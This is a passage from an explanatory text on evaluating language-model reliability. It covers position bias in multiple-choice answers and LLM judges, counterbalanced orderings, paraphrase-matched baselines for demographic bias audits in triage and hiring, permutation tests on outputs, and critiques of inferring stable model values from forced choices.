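Random variation explained few of the flips when the models replied with only a letter, but many more when they reasoned. With reasoning, the gap in flip rate between the four orders and the four identical runs fell from about 45 points to 26 for Llama, from 30 to 13 for Qwen, and from about 20 to 9 for the other two. Llama's overall flip rate barely changed, apparently because it became less sensitive to order while its random variation increased. These figures are rough because the repeats cover only 100 questions.

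Flaws in the questions may also cause some flips. Of the 1,140 MMLU questions, 78 had an option such as "all of the above" or "none of the above", and rotating the options can change which ones it refers to. These questions could account for up to 6.8 percentage points of any model's flip rate, which is a third of the rate for GPT-4.1 mini.

The same questions show why a tester should not calculate RStd from a single order. In another experiment, Hanna and Feng showed the models one option at a time and asked for a score from 0 to 100, which ruled out position bias. Yet GPT-4.1 mini was right on only 77.4% of the questions whose correct answer was D in the original list, against 83.5% to 86.6% for the other letters. In 41 questions, the correct answer was "All of the above" or something similar, and in 37 of these it was option D. A model can't sensibly score such an option without seeing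 the others. Without these questions, accuracy for D was 82.6%. Rotating the options avoids this problem because each question's correct answer appears once in every position.

Making a model less sensitive to order does not necessarily make it more accurate. In one method, the model first answers without seeing the options, and a second call matches its answer to one of them. This cut GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU from 20.3% to 12.6% and its RStd from 2.0 to 0.5, with no clear change in accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, it raised Qwen's flip rate by 5.8 points and lowered its accuracy by 5.4 points. When a program instead matched the answer to an option by text similarity, order could no longer have any effect, but GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU fell from 81.8% to 46.7%.

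### Two texts before a judge

A judge compares 100 pairs of texts, each with one text from system X and one from system Y, and sees every pair in both orders. The same text wins both times in 70 pairs. The text shown first wins both times in 25 pairs, and the text shown second wins both times in 5.

The judge is consistent on 70% of pairs. Its bias is towards the first text, which it favours in 25 of the other 30 pairs (83%). If these contradictions were only repeat noise, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about three times in 10,000.

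Suppose X wins 40 of the 70 consistent pairs. If the tester always puts X first, X also wins the 25 pairs that go to the first text, for a total of 65. If Y always comes first, X instead gains only the 5 pairs that go to the second text, for a total of 45. A tester who used one order would therefore report a clear win or a narrow loss for X, without seeing that 30 verdicts depended on the order. Choosing the order at random for each pair would give X about 55 wins on average, the same as using both orders, but would still not reveal those 30 pairs.

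Asking in both orders also pulls the score towards 50%, because each inconsistent pair gives one win to each side. If $s$ is the share of inconsistent pairs and $c$ is X's share of wins in the consistent ones, X's overall share is

$$w = (1-s)\,c + \frac{s}{2}.$$

Here $c$ is 57% and $w$ is 55%. If $s$ were 0.4 and X won 90% of the consistent pairs, its score would be only 74%.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, separate preference from position using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that one text wins divided by the probability that the other does. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the judge's preference for X's text and $\beta$ its preference for the first place. The log-odds that X wins are

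$$\ell_{\text{first}} = 2\theta + 2\beta, \qquad \ell_{\text{second}} = 2\theta - 2\beta,$$

depending on where X's text appears. It follows that $\theta = (\ell_{\text{first}}+\ell_{\text{second}})/4$ and $\beta = (\ell_{\text{first}}-\ell_{\text{second}})/4$. With only one order, the tester can estimate the sum $\theta+\beta$ but not its parts, so a better text looks the same as a better place.

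They had three models judge pairs of summaries in both orders at temperature zero. The table covers only the pairs whose verdict changed with the order. "Other changes" includes pairs that the judge called a tie in only one order.

| Judge | First text won both times | Second text won both times | Other changes | Estimated $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.11 |
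| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −2.35 |

All three models leaned towards the second summary, unlike the judge in the example. By these estimates, if two summaries were equally good and the judge did not call a tie, Claude would pick the second 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and DeepSeek 55%. In the 794 pairs where Claude chose the second summary both times, it could have answered "tie" instead.

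Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek as effectively free of position bias, because the range of plausible values for its $\beta$ includes zero. But the raw counts of 68 to 38 suggest a slight lean. If the pairs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 200 tests. For all three judges, the lean could be a preference for a letter rather than for a position, because the prompt always labelled the second summary "Assistant B".

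Language models can also lean strongly towards either the first or the second text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which language models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The models saw each pair in both orders. In the 27 runs that recorded the position of the chosen text, the model picked the first text between 11% and 92% of the time. Żatuchin counted an item as "decided by content" if the same text won in both orders, and as "decided by position" if the same place won. The share decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%.

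The second label is too strong, because repeat noise alone can produce the same pattern in up to half the pairs. In 18 of the 27 runs, the model-written text's win rate differed significantly depending on whether it came first or second, which is better evidence of position bias. The bias can also vary between runs. In a film comparison, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day.

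The pull towards 50% can create a false finding about a judge's taste. Llama 3.1 70B preferred its own product descriptions to human ones 63% of the time, while the other four models preferred Llama's descriptions about 83% of the time. Llama therefore seems to like its own writing less than the others do. But it chose by position in 72% of these pairs, compared with 26% for the others. Solving the formula above for $c$ gives about 96% for Llama and 94% for the other models, so the apparent dislike disappears. (The paper's text presents 0.83 as Llama's own share before position bias lowers it to 0.63, but its table shows that 0.83 is the average for the other judges.)

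### Long lists

A program that assists doctors may have to pick one diagnosis from dozens. Lin and colleagues gave open models between 5 and 160 candidate answers, only one of them correct, on tasks that included medical diagnosis and choosing relevant documents. Accuracy fell as the lists grew. Longer lists contain more plausible wrong answers, so this drop alone doesn't show an order effect.

The researchers therefore kept the wrong candidates the same and moved only the right one. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right candidate less often the later it came, and the difference grew with the length of the list. They also identified which wrong candidate the model preferred before they inserted the right answer. The model was more likely to still choose that candidate when the right answer came late.

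The amount of text also matters, but less. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of unrelated text to a prompt never lowered Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, but it lowered accuracy on diagnoses from hospital records by 3.5 to 8.5 points.

With 160 candidates, combining the answers from several shuffled orders raised accuracy by about 20 points on both datasets. Choosing a winner from each of several small groups and then choosing among the winners also raised it by about 20 points. The gain is much smaller with four options. In Hanna and Feng's tests, a majority vote over the four rotations of the options raised the models' accuracy on MMLU by 0.3 to 2.8 points.

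### Do people react to order too?

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) roughly compares language models with people. Thousands of simulated users, each played by a language model, chose four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some saw the titles in random order, with counts of how often earlier users had recommended each song. Others saw such counts with the most recommended songs at the top. The researchers measured how far the recommendations diverged from those of users who saw no counts. They compared the results with Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded songs under similar conditions.

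Putting popular songs first raised the models' average divergence by about 65%. The models' divergence was about nine times the human figure when the order was random and four times when popular songs came first, which implies that human divergence roughly tripled or quadrupled. People therefore seem to have reacted proportionally more to the ordered list than the models did.

This is weak evidence about position bias, because the song at the top was also the most popular. The human experiment also changed the layout from a grid to a list, and the models' prompt stated that the order reflected popularity. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data as a qualitative benchmark, since the songs and tasks differed. A fair test would show people and models the same lists in random order, without counts.

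### Choosing the orders to run

A tester can measure position effects and average them out by presenting a balanced set of orders, which is called *counterbalancing*. The main designs differ in what they balance and how many prompts they need. The table is based on four options and the 1,140 MMLU questions above.

| Design | Orders per question | Calls for 1,140 questions | What it balances |
|---|---|---|---|
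| Original and reverse | 2 | 2,280 | each option comes before every other option once |
| Cyclic rotation | 4 | 4,560 | each option is in each place once |
| Full permutation | 24 | 27,360 | everything |

With two texts, all three designs are the same and take two calls. With four options, reversing the list keeps the two middle options in the middle, so it shows little about the difference between the middle and the ends. Cyclic rotation puts every option in every place but mostly keeps the same neighbours together, and option 1 comes before option 2 in three of the four orders. A better set of four orders is the balanced Latin square 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132. Each option is in each place once and comes directly after every other option once.

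Ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders and eight solved examples have 40,320, so testing every order is often impractical. Even cyclic rotation takes 160 calls per question for a list of 160 candidates. A random sample of orders is more practical in these cases. Whatever the design, the tester also needs the same number of runs in one fixed order to measure how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. A test with four rotations needs four identical runs, one of which can be taken from the rotations.

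Averaging over a balanced set of orders stops a preference for one position from favouring either side in the score. In the example of 100 pairs, averaging corrects X's 65 wins to 55, but the judge's verdict still changes with the order on 30 pairs. Unless developers train the model to ignore order, anyone who asks only once gets a verdict that may depend on the order. An employer who acts on single verdicts could instead ask about each applicant with the options in both orders and have a person decide whenever the answers differ.

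## How can the effect of a particular change be told apart from general sensitivity?

Changing "she" to "he" in a medical question changes both the patient's sex and the text. If the model then gives a different diagnosis, it may have reacted to the patient's sex, or its answers may change after almost any edit. Repeating the same prompt can't separate these explanations, because it only measures how much the answers vary when the text stays the same.

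*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on the records of 352 children in an emergency department. The models rated each child's urgency from 1 to 5, with and without an added line about the child's circumstances. Seven models gave identical ratings in all five repeats of the unchanged records, so for them any new rating came from the added line. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the seven, a line about unstable housing or homelessness changed 18.2% of ratings. A line about stable, permanent housing changed 18.8%, and a line giving the language as English changed 19.0%, so the 18.2% is not good evidence of bias on its own.

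### One edit, several changes

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to an assumption in causal inference called *treatment variation irrelevance*, which is that every way of making a change has the same effect. This assumption is often false. For example, losing ten kilos by dieting affects a person's health differently from losing ten kilos through illness, so "the effect of losing ten kilos" isn't a single quantity.

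A tester can present an applicant as a woman through a first name, a pronoun or a stated sex, and each puts different words in the prompt. The model receives the new fact and the new words together, which makes the edit a *compound treatment*. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the choice of cue can change a study's conclusions.

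Yang and colleagues list three remedies from the statistical literature. Researchers can define the change so narrowly that all versions of it have the same effect, try many versions and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect across versions. They use a form of the third, checking whether the change has a larger effect than a harmless rewording of similar size.

### Three levels of comparison

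A tester can compare three levels of variation. Repeating the prompt unchanged shows the noise between identical calls. A benign paraphrase adds the model's sensitivity to wording, and the targeted edit adds any effect of the factor under study. Suppose an employer finds that 10% of verdicts on CVs differ between identical calls, 14% after a paraphrase and 15% after a new name. The new name seems to add five points when compared with the repeats, but it adds only one when compared with the paraphrase.

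The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the targeted edit. Yang and colleagues reworded between 5% and 60% of each of 100 patient descriptions and had Llama-3.1-8B answer questions about the patients. When the question was whether the patient could manage at home, the flip rate rose from 6% with the smallest rewordings to 14% with the largest. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase of half the text could therefore hide a real effect of gender.

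To match the sizes, they counted how many tokens the targeted edit changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts and got feedback on how much each one changed. In one patient's message, the gender swap changed one token out of 58. The matching paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of an intense ache. As a simpler baseline, they put the same irrelevant sentence about a family member before every description.

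### Measuring changes that flip nothing

A flip rate misses any change that leaves the greedy answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "invite" from 0.8 for Thomas Berger to 0.6 for Amina Yusuf. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities, mainly with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD). Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities of the options before and after an edit, and let $M$ be the average of the two. Then

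$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

The JSD is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no option is possible under both versions. In the CV example, $P$ is (0.8, 0.2), $Q$ is (0.6, 0.4) and $M$ is (0.7, 0.3). The first sum is

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.7} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.3} = 0.037,$$

the second is 0.033, and the JSD is half their total, or 0.035.

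Since the JSD is never negative, almost any edit produces an average above zero. The paired test therefore subtracts the paraphrase's JSD from the targeted edit's JSD on the same item, and a one-sided t-test checks whether the average difference is above zero. Flip rates are defined only for the whole set of items, so they need a different test. Yang and colleagues resample the items with replacement 1,000 times and count how often the targeted edit's flip rate no longer exceeds the paraphrase's.

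The JSD is the same whether an edit helps or harms the person. To find the direction, they fit the regression

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the log-odds of an answer after the targeted edit minus its log-odds after the paraphrase, $\varepsilon_i$ is random error, and $d_i$ is +1 if the edit turns a man into a woman and −1 if it does the reverse. Suppose the log-odds fall by 0.6 when men become women and rise by 0.4 when women become men. With equal numbers of each edit, $\beta$ is −0.5. The log-odds also fall by 0.1 whichever way the gender changes, but this cancels out of $\beta$.

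### Gender and style in medical questions

Yang and colleagues first tried the comparison on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They kept 919 questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender should not matter. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a matched paraphrase. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), and this p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly two percentage points fewer changed answers after the gender swap to three points more.

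The larger of the two models, with 70 billion parameters, gave a different result. It changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.038), a difference of about 13 questions. So gender seemed to have a small effect on this model beyond that of rewording.

Their main example is a re-analysis of MedPerturb. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to edit descriptions of patients in four ways. It swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of gender, added hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of" ("uncertain"), or added exclamations and words such as "really" ("colorful"). Four models and a panel of medical students then judged whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed resources such as a lab test. The researchers concluded that gender and style influence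 the models more than they influence clinicians.

MedPerturb had no paraphrase baseline, and its measure of stability can mislead. It used *mutual information*, which measures how well the answers before an edit predict the answers after it. This is low whenever nearly all the answers are the same, even if none of them change. A model that recommends tests for 99 patients out of 100 and never changes an answer scores 0.06. A person who recommends them for half the patients and changes 20% of the answers scores 0.19, and so looks more stable. The models in MedPerturb recommended resources for nearly everyone and home care for almost no one, so one-sided answers could explain much of the gap in measured stability between models and people.

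Yang and colleagues re-ran the four gender and style edits on 100 patients with two Llama models. They compared each edit with matched paraphrases on three questions, using five measures, which made 120 tests in total. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five involved the colorful edit and the smaller model, and they amount to two effects because several measures detected the same changes. The edit affected whether the model recommended home care and whether it told the patient to come in.

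They also compared each edited prompt with repeats of the unchanged prompt, drawing ten answers per prompt. The table counts the combinations of question and model in which an edit had a significant effect. The last column counts a combination if the effect was significant on at least one of five measures.

| Edit | Larger than repeat noise | Larger than a matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
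| Gender removed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Uncertain | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Colorful | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The edit's effect exceeded repeat noise in 14 of the 24 combinations, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the paraphrase's effect. Some of the drop from 14 to 2 may come from the tests themselves. The second test is harder to pass because the edit has to make a bigger difference than another edit does, not just a detectable one. The two tests also use different data, and Yang and colleagues do not estimate how much this contributes.

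The effects that paraphrasing could account for were mostly effects of style. In ten of the 12 gender combinations, the edit changed the results no more than repeating the same prompt did, so there was no effect to account for.

The estimated effect of an edit also depends on the baseline. On the question about home care, the colorful edit flipped the smaller model's answers 26 points more often than the irrelevant sentence did, and 17 points more often than the paraphrase. For the larger model, the differences were 10 points for the sentence and only 2 for the paraphrase.

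### Could the test have found an effect?

A method that never detects anything would also have found no effect of gender, so Yang and colleagues ran a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answer flipped for 87% of patients and the larger model's for 96%. Paraphrases almost never flipped the answer. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046). In simulations with no true effect, the tests gave false alarms 4.3% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

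The positive control changes the right answer, so its effect is very easy to detect, and detecting it doesn't show that 100 patients are enough to detect a moderate effect. Suppose a gender swap and a paraphrase each flip about 10% of answers, independently of each other. With 100 patients and the corrected threshold, the swap would have to flip roughly 11 points more than the paraphrase to count as significant. The JSD is more sensitive, because it also measures changes in probability that don't flip an answer. But finding no effect of gender in 100 patients is still weak evidence that there is none. A stronger claim would need a margin set in advance, like the one Abdullah X used for surnames.

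Aljohani and colleagues used positive controls of different strengths. Adding that the child was having a seizure changed 86% of Qwen2.5-7B's ratings, while adding that the child would probably need lab tests, scans and treatment changed 37%. In a version of the model that they had trained further on triage cases, lines about the child's circumstances changed only about 5% of ratings. Adding the seizure changed all of them, so the model wasn't ignoring all added text.

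### When direction matters more than size

Two edits can change about the same number of answers but affect a group very differently. A line about stable housing changed Qwen2.5-7B's urgency ratings about as often as a line about unstable housing did, but mostly in the opposite direction. The stable-housing line made 18.2% of the ratings less urgent and 0.6% more urgent, while the unstable-housing line made 2.6% less urgent and 15.6% more urgent. Comparing only the two flip rates would have missed this effect of the line's content.

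Suppose paraphrasing a CV flips 14% of an employer's verdicts, with seven invitations lost and seven gained per 100 applicants. Changing the name also flips 14%, but with nine lost and five gained. Among 10,000 applicants, the paraphrase changes who gets an invitation but hardly changes the total, because the gains and losses mostly cancel. The new name reduces the total by about 400. Comparing only the flip rates would not reveal this difference between the name and the paraphrase.

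In Young and Matthews' triage study, DeepSeek's flip rate showed no effect of gender, but the direction of its flips did. The MedPerturb re-analysis did not test direction, so it could have missed a similar bias.

#### Bias-in-Bios

Yang and colleagues tested whether changing gender shifts a model's answers in a consistent direction. They asked two Qwen3 models to name the person's profession in 4,472 Bias-in-Bios biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Changing the person from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. This shift was highly statistically significant, even though the gender swap changed only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did.

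The models were nearly certain about most of the biographies, so few answers flipped. A shift of −0.5 in log-odds lowers a probability of 50% to 38%. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, and at log-odds of 15, the same shift leaves the probability above 99.9999%. The bias is real, but it changes the chosen profession only in close cases. It may also reflect a true pattern, since most nurses are women. Whether a model should use that pattern depends on what the answer is for.

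A tiny shift can look large in standardized units if it is very consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) has language models play survey respondents and changes one detail of each profile, such as gender. A common measure of effect size divides the average shift by how much the shifts vary between respondents, so it becomes very large when every score rises by almost the same small amount. The study therefore also compares the average shift with how much 263 real people differ from each other.

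#### DiscrimEval

DiscrimEval is a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, designed to detect discrimination. Yang and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios to compare a 60-year-old white man with 14 other profiles, each differing in gender, race or age. For Llama-3.1-70B, making the person Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. But for both models tested, none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase.

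These tests ignored the direction of the shifts, so they can't show that the shift of 1.00 was random. Suppose changing the race raises the log-odds by exactly 1.00 in every scenario, while paraphrases shift them up or down at random with a standard deviation of 1.25. The average size of the shift is then about 1.00 in both cases, so comparing sizes would show no difference. But if the shifts are averaged with their signs over 70 scenarios, the random ones would come out close to zero, with a standard error of 0.15, while those from changing the race would average 1.00, almost seven standard errors from zero.

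Yang and colleagues did not use their regression here because every profile differs from the same reference person, so there are no swaps in the opposite direction. They could still have averaged the signed differences between each profile and its paraphrase. Without that average, the result shows that changing the profile did not move the answers further than rewording did, but it does not show whether the changes favoured some groups.

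### Comparing free-text answers

When the outputs are free text rather than choices or ratings, a tester can compare whole sets of them with a *permutation test*. The method is easiest to see with the verdicts from the CV test at the start, where Thomas Berger got 16 invitations in 20 trials and Amina Yusuf got 11. If the name makes no difference, it doesn't matter which verdict belongs to which name, so the tester can pool the 40 verdicts, shuffle them, deal them into two groups of 20 and repeat this thousands of times. About 18% of the shuffles produce a gap of at least five invitations in either direction, so the observed gap could easily be chance.

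Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) extend this to text in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They collect $k$ outputs from the original prompt and $k$ from the edited one, and turn each output into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. They then calculate two sets of similarities. The first compares the original outputs with each other, which shows how much they vary when the prompt stays the same. The second compares each original output with each output from the edited prompt. If the edit has no effect, the two sets should look alike.

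The distance between the two sets, which Rauba and colleagues measure with the JSD, is the test statistic $T$. To find out how large $T$ would be by chance, they shuffle all $2k$ outputs between the two groups and calculate it again, $B$ times. If $c$ of these shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+c}{1+B}.$$

The test shuffles the outputs rather than the similarities because each output contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not independent. Shuffling requires no further calls to the model.

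#### Doctors, comedians and cholesterol

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" before a medical question. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the medical roles had no significant effect, while the other roles had a significant effect in five of eight tests. For seven smaller models, the medical roles had a significant effect in seven of 28 tests and the other roles in six of 28. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, matched the expected pattern as well as GPT-3.5 did.

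The finding about medical roles depends on the embedding model used to measure similarity. With any of three alternative models, all eight roles had a significant effect, including "doctor". The size of the effects was more consistent, as "child" and "comedian" shifted the answers several times as much as any medical role with all three alternatives.

Almost any edit to a prompt changes the probabilities of the model's outputs a little, so a test of whether two output distributions are exactly the same will find an effect of almost any edit if it is sensitive enough and has enough samples. The tester therefore needs to compare the effect with that of a harmless edit to see whether it is larger.

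Rauba and colleagues include such edits in another experiment, on advice about heart disease. They made some changes to the patient's details that should not affect the advice, such as a new name, and some that should, such as a diagnosis of diabetes. They set the threshold so that the test flagged 5% of the irrelevant changes. Across eight models, the test flagged between 2% and 23% of the relevant changes. The models may have given nearly the same advice whatever the patient's condition, or the test may have missed real differences. A positive control in which the advice obviously changes would help to distinguish between these explanations.

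A non-significant result means only that the test did not detect a shift in meaning with that embedding model and that number of samples. The two sets of answers may still differ in ways that the similarities do not capture.

### How benign is the paraphrase?

The comparison in *Compared to What?* works only if the paraphrases don't change anything relevant to the task. Even replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" might suggest slightly worse pain, which is relevant to triage, while the patient's gender usually isn't.

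Larger paraphrases are more likely to change what the patient reported. The style edits typically changed more than half of a description's tokens, and some changed several times as many tokens as the original contained. For the message about the ache, GPT-5.2 had to write a much longer paraphrase to match the colorful version, and it added that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which the patient had not said. If changes like this flip answers for good medical reasons, the baseline is too high and the test may miss real effects of style.

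Yang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases can make the test too strict by changing the meaning. However, only 22% of the largest paraphrases came within half a point of their target size, and the rest changed too little. This makes it easier for a style edit to exceed the baseline. The mismatch may have contributed a little to the effect of the colorful edit, but it can't explain why the uncertain edit had no effect. For gender, 98% of the paraphrases matched in size.

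One partial check is to measure whether the benign edits change accuracy. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) ran 26 models on each question of a statistics test, 30 times with added context and 30 times without. The differences in the number of correct answers centred on zero for every model. This rules out a large overall bias, but edits that make some questions easier and others harder would produce the same average.

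The choice of baseline can also change the result of a directional test. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, descriptions of 50 patients in pain. Changing the patient from a white man to an Asian man lowered the log-odds of treatment by 0.087 (p < 0.001) compared with adding an irrelevant sentence, but by only 0.004 (p = 0.43) compared with a matched paraphrase. Because all the edits went from white to Asian, any average effect of the baseline itself remained in the comparison. It would have cancelled out if half the edits had gone each way.

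An edit of the same form as the targeted one is often a better control than a paraphrase. Examples include Xie and colleagues' swaps between names of the same gender and the pair of lines about stable and unstable housing. In each case, the control and the targeted edit put the same kind of words in the same place, whereas a paraphrase changes a different part of the text. Some edits have no such match. A "colorful" edit, for example, has no neutral equivalent of the same length, and in such cases a paraphrase may be the best control available.

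### Which comparison to use

Each comparison answers a different question, and a tester who wants to know several of these things needs several of them.

| Comparison | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt and unchanged repeats | Does the edit change the answers at all? | whether any other edit would do the same |
| Size of the change and that of a matched paraphrase | Does the edit change answers more than rewording does? | which way the answers move |
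| Average change, with its sign | Does the edit favour one group? | how often individual answers change |
| Two opposite edits of the same form | Does the content of the edit matter? | whether it ought to matter |

For an employer worried about discrimination, the signed average matters most. If the new name lowers the invitation rate by four percentage points and paraphrases have no average effect, applicants with that name are at a disadvantage even if paraphrases flip just as many verdicts. For an applicant who gets only one verdict, the overall flip rates matter too. If paraphrasing a CV flips 14% of verdicts, many decisions would still depend on the wording after the bias against a name was removed.

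## Do unstable answers show that a model has no settled preferences or values?

Unstable answers count against some claims about a model's preferences, but they don't show that it has none. A person who prefers the sea on Monday and the mountains on Tuesday may like both equally, may have pictured different places each time, or may never have thought about it. Some researchers find that a model's choices are consistent enough with each other to count as a system of values. Critics reply that this consistency depends on how the tester asks. Both sides treat a preference as a pattern in a model's choices, which a model could have without feeling anything.

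### From choices to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The prompt asked which outcome the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome. The list makes 124,750 possible pairs, so they tested only some, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value.

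To turn the counts into a utility function, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The outcome with the higher draw wins, so

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose a model chooses a horse over $10 in nine of ten trials when the horse comes first and in seven of ten when it comes second. The average is 80%, and $\Phi(0.84) = 0.80$, so the fraction in brackets should be 0.84. A program looks for the means and variances that best fit all the pairs together.

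A model with coherent preferences should rarely make cyclic choices, preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

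They also tested whether the utilities stay stable when the prompt changes. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed capitals, punctuation and spelling, rephrased the questions, replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, and put the questions after long extracts from software projects. The utilities stayed strongly correlated across these changes for both models they tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

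A high correlation across such a varied list mostly reflects the large differences. Almost any sensible ordering puts a fall in poverty far above an asteroid strike, so the correlation says little about close calls. The paper's most striking claims depend on close calls, such as its finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units of each good:

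$$U(N) = a\ln N + b.$$

If two countries have the same $a$ but different values of $b$, one life in the second country is worth $e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$ lives in the first. If saving ten times as many lives raises utility by 0.2, then a gap of 0.2 between the two values of $b$ makes one life in the second country worth ten in the first, and a gap of 0.1 makes it worth about three. A small shift in the fitted utilities can therefore change this ratio a great deal.

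### Allowing "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, and on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. They presented every pair of countries in both orders, with three trials at temperature 1. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale but chose "No preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale.

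Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice shaped the apparent bias. Forcing a choice can't be the whole explanation, because a model with no leaning would split its choices evenly, and every country would score about the same. GPT-4o may have a weak leaning that appears only when it has to choose, or it may have learned in training to call all lives equal when it can. Either way, "ten American lives for one Japanese life" poorly describes a model that declines to rank the countries when the scale includes that option.

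In another experiment, Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. But neighbouring answers on the four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so 0.114 is only about a third of a step. The result is therefore a strong objection to claims that a model shares the views of one country rather than another, but a weaker objection to the claim that it has any stable opinions.

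### Making one option better

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally still choose A over B after A improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*, using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each outcome, they made a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, that differed in the quality or intensity of one feature, such as how good a generator is. They left out outcomes that could vary only in amount. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people had faulty ones revised, and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed.

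Each model compared every step of each ladder with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair, with each option coming first in half the trials. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the seven steps of one ladder beat the same outcome. A curve passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. Across 16 set-ups, an average of 59.5% of curves passed, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. A model's preferences may therefore form a cycle, in which it prefers an improved version of outcome A to the original A, the original A to B, and B to the improved A.

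This is compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Cycles are most likely among options that are close in value, as steps on a ladder often are. Three outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 are usually much further apart.

The test behind the pass rate can be too strict, because any drop makes a curve fail. Suppose the chance of choosing the ladder's outcome rises evenly from 35% at the bottom to 65% at the top. With 20 independent trials per step, each step has a 31% chance of scoring lower than the one below, and at least about nine in ten curves would fail. Most of the models ran at temperature zero, which removes much of this noise. But for GLM-4.5 Base, the model with the lowest pass rate, Ajayi and colleagues used probabilities instead of counting answers. Probabilities almost never tie, so even tiny changes can register as drops. GLM's curves otherwise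 rose smoothly, and the closest never-falling curve explained 96% of their variation.

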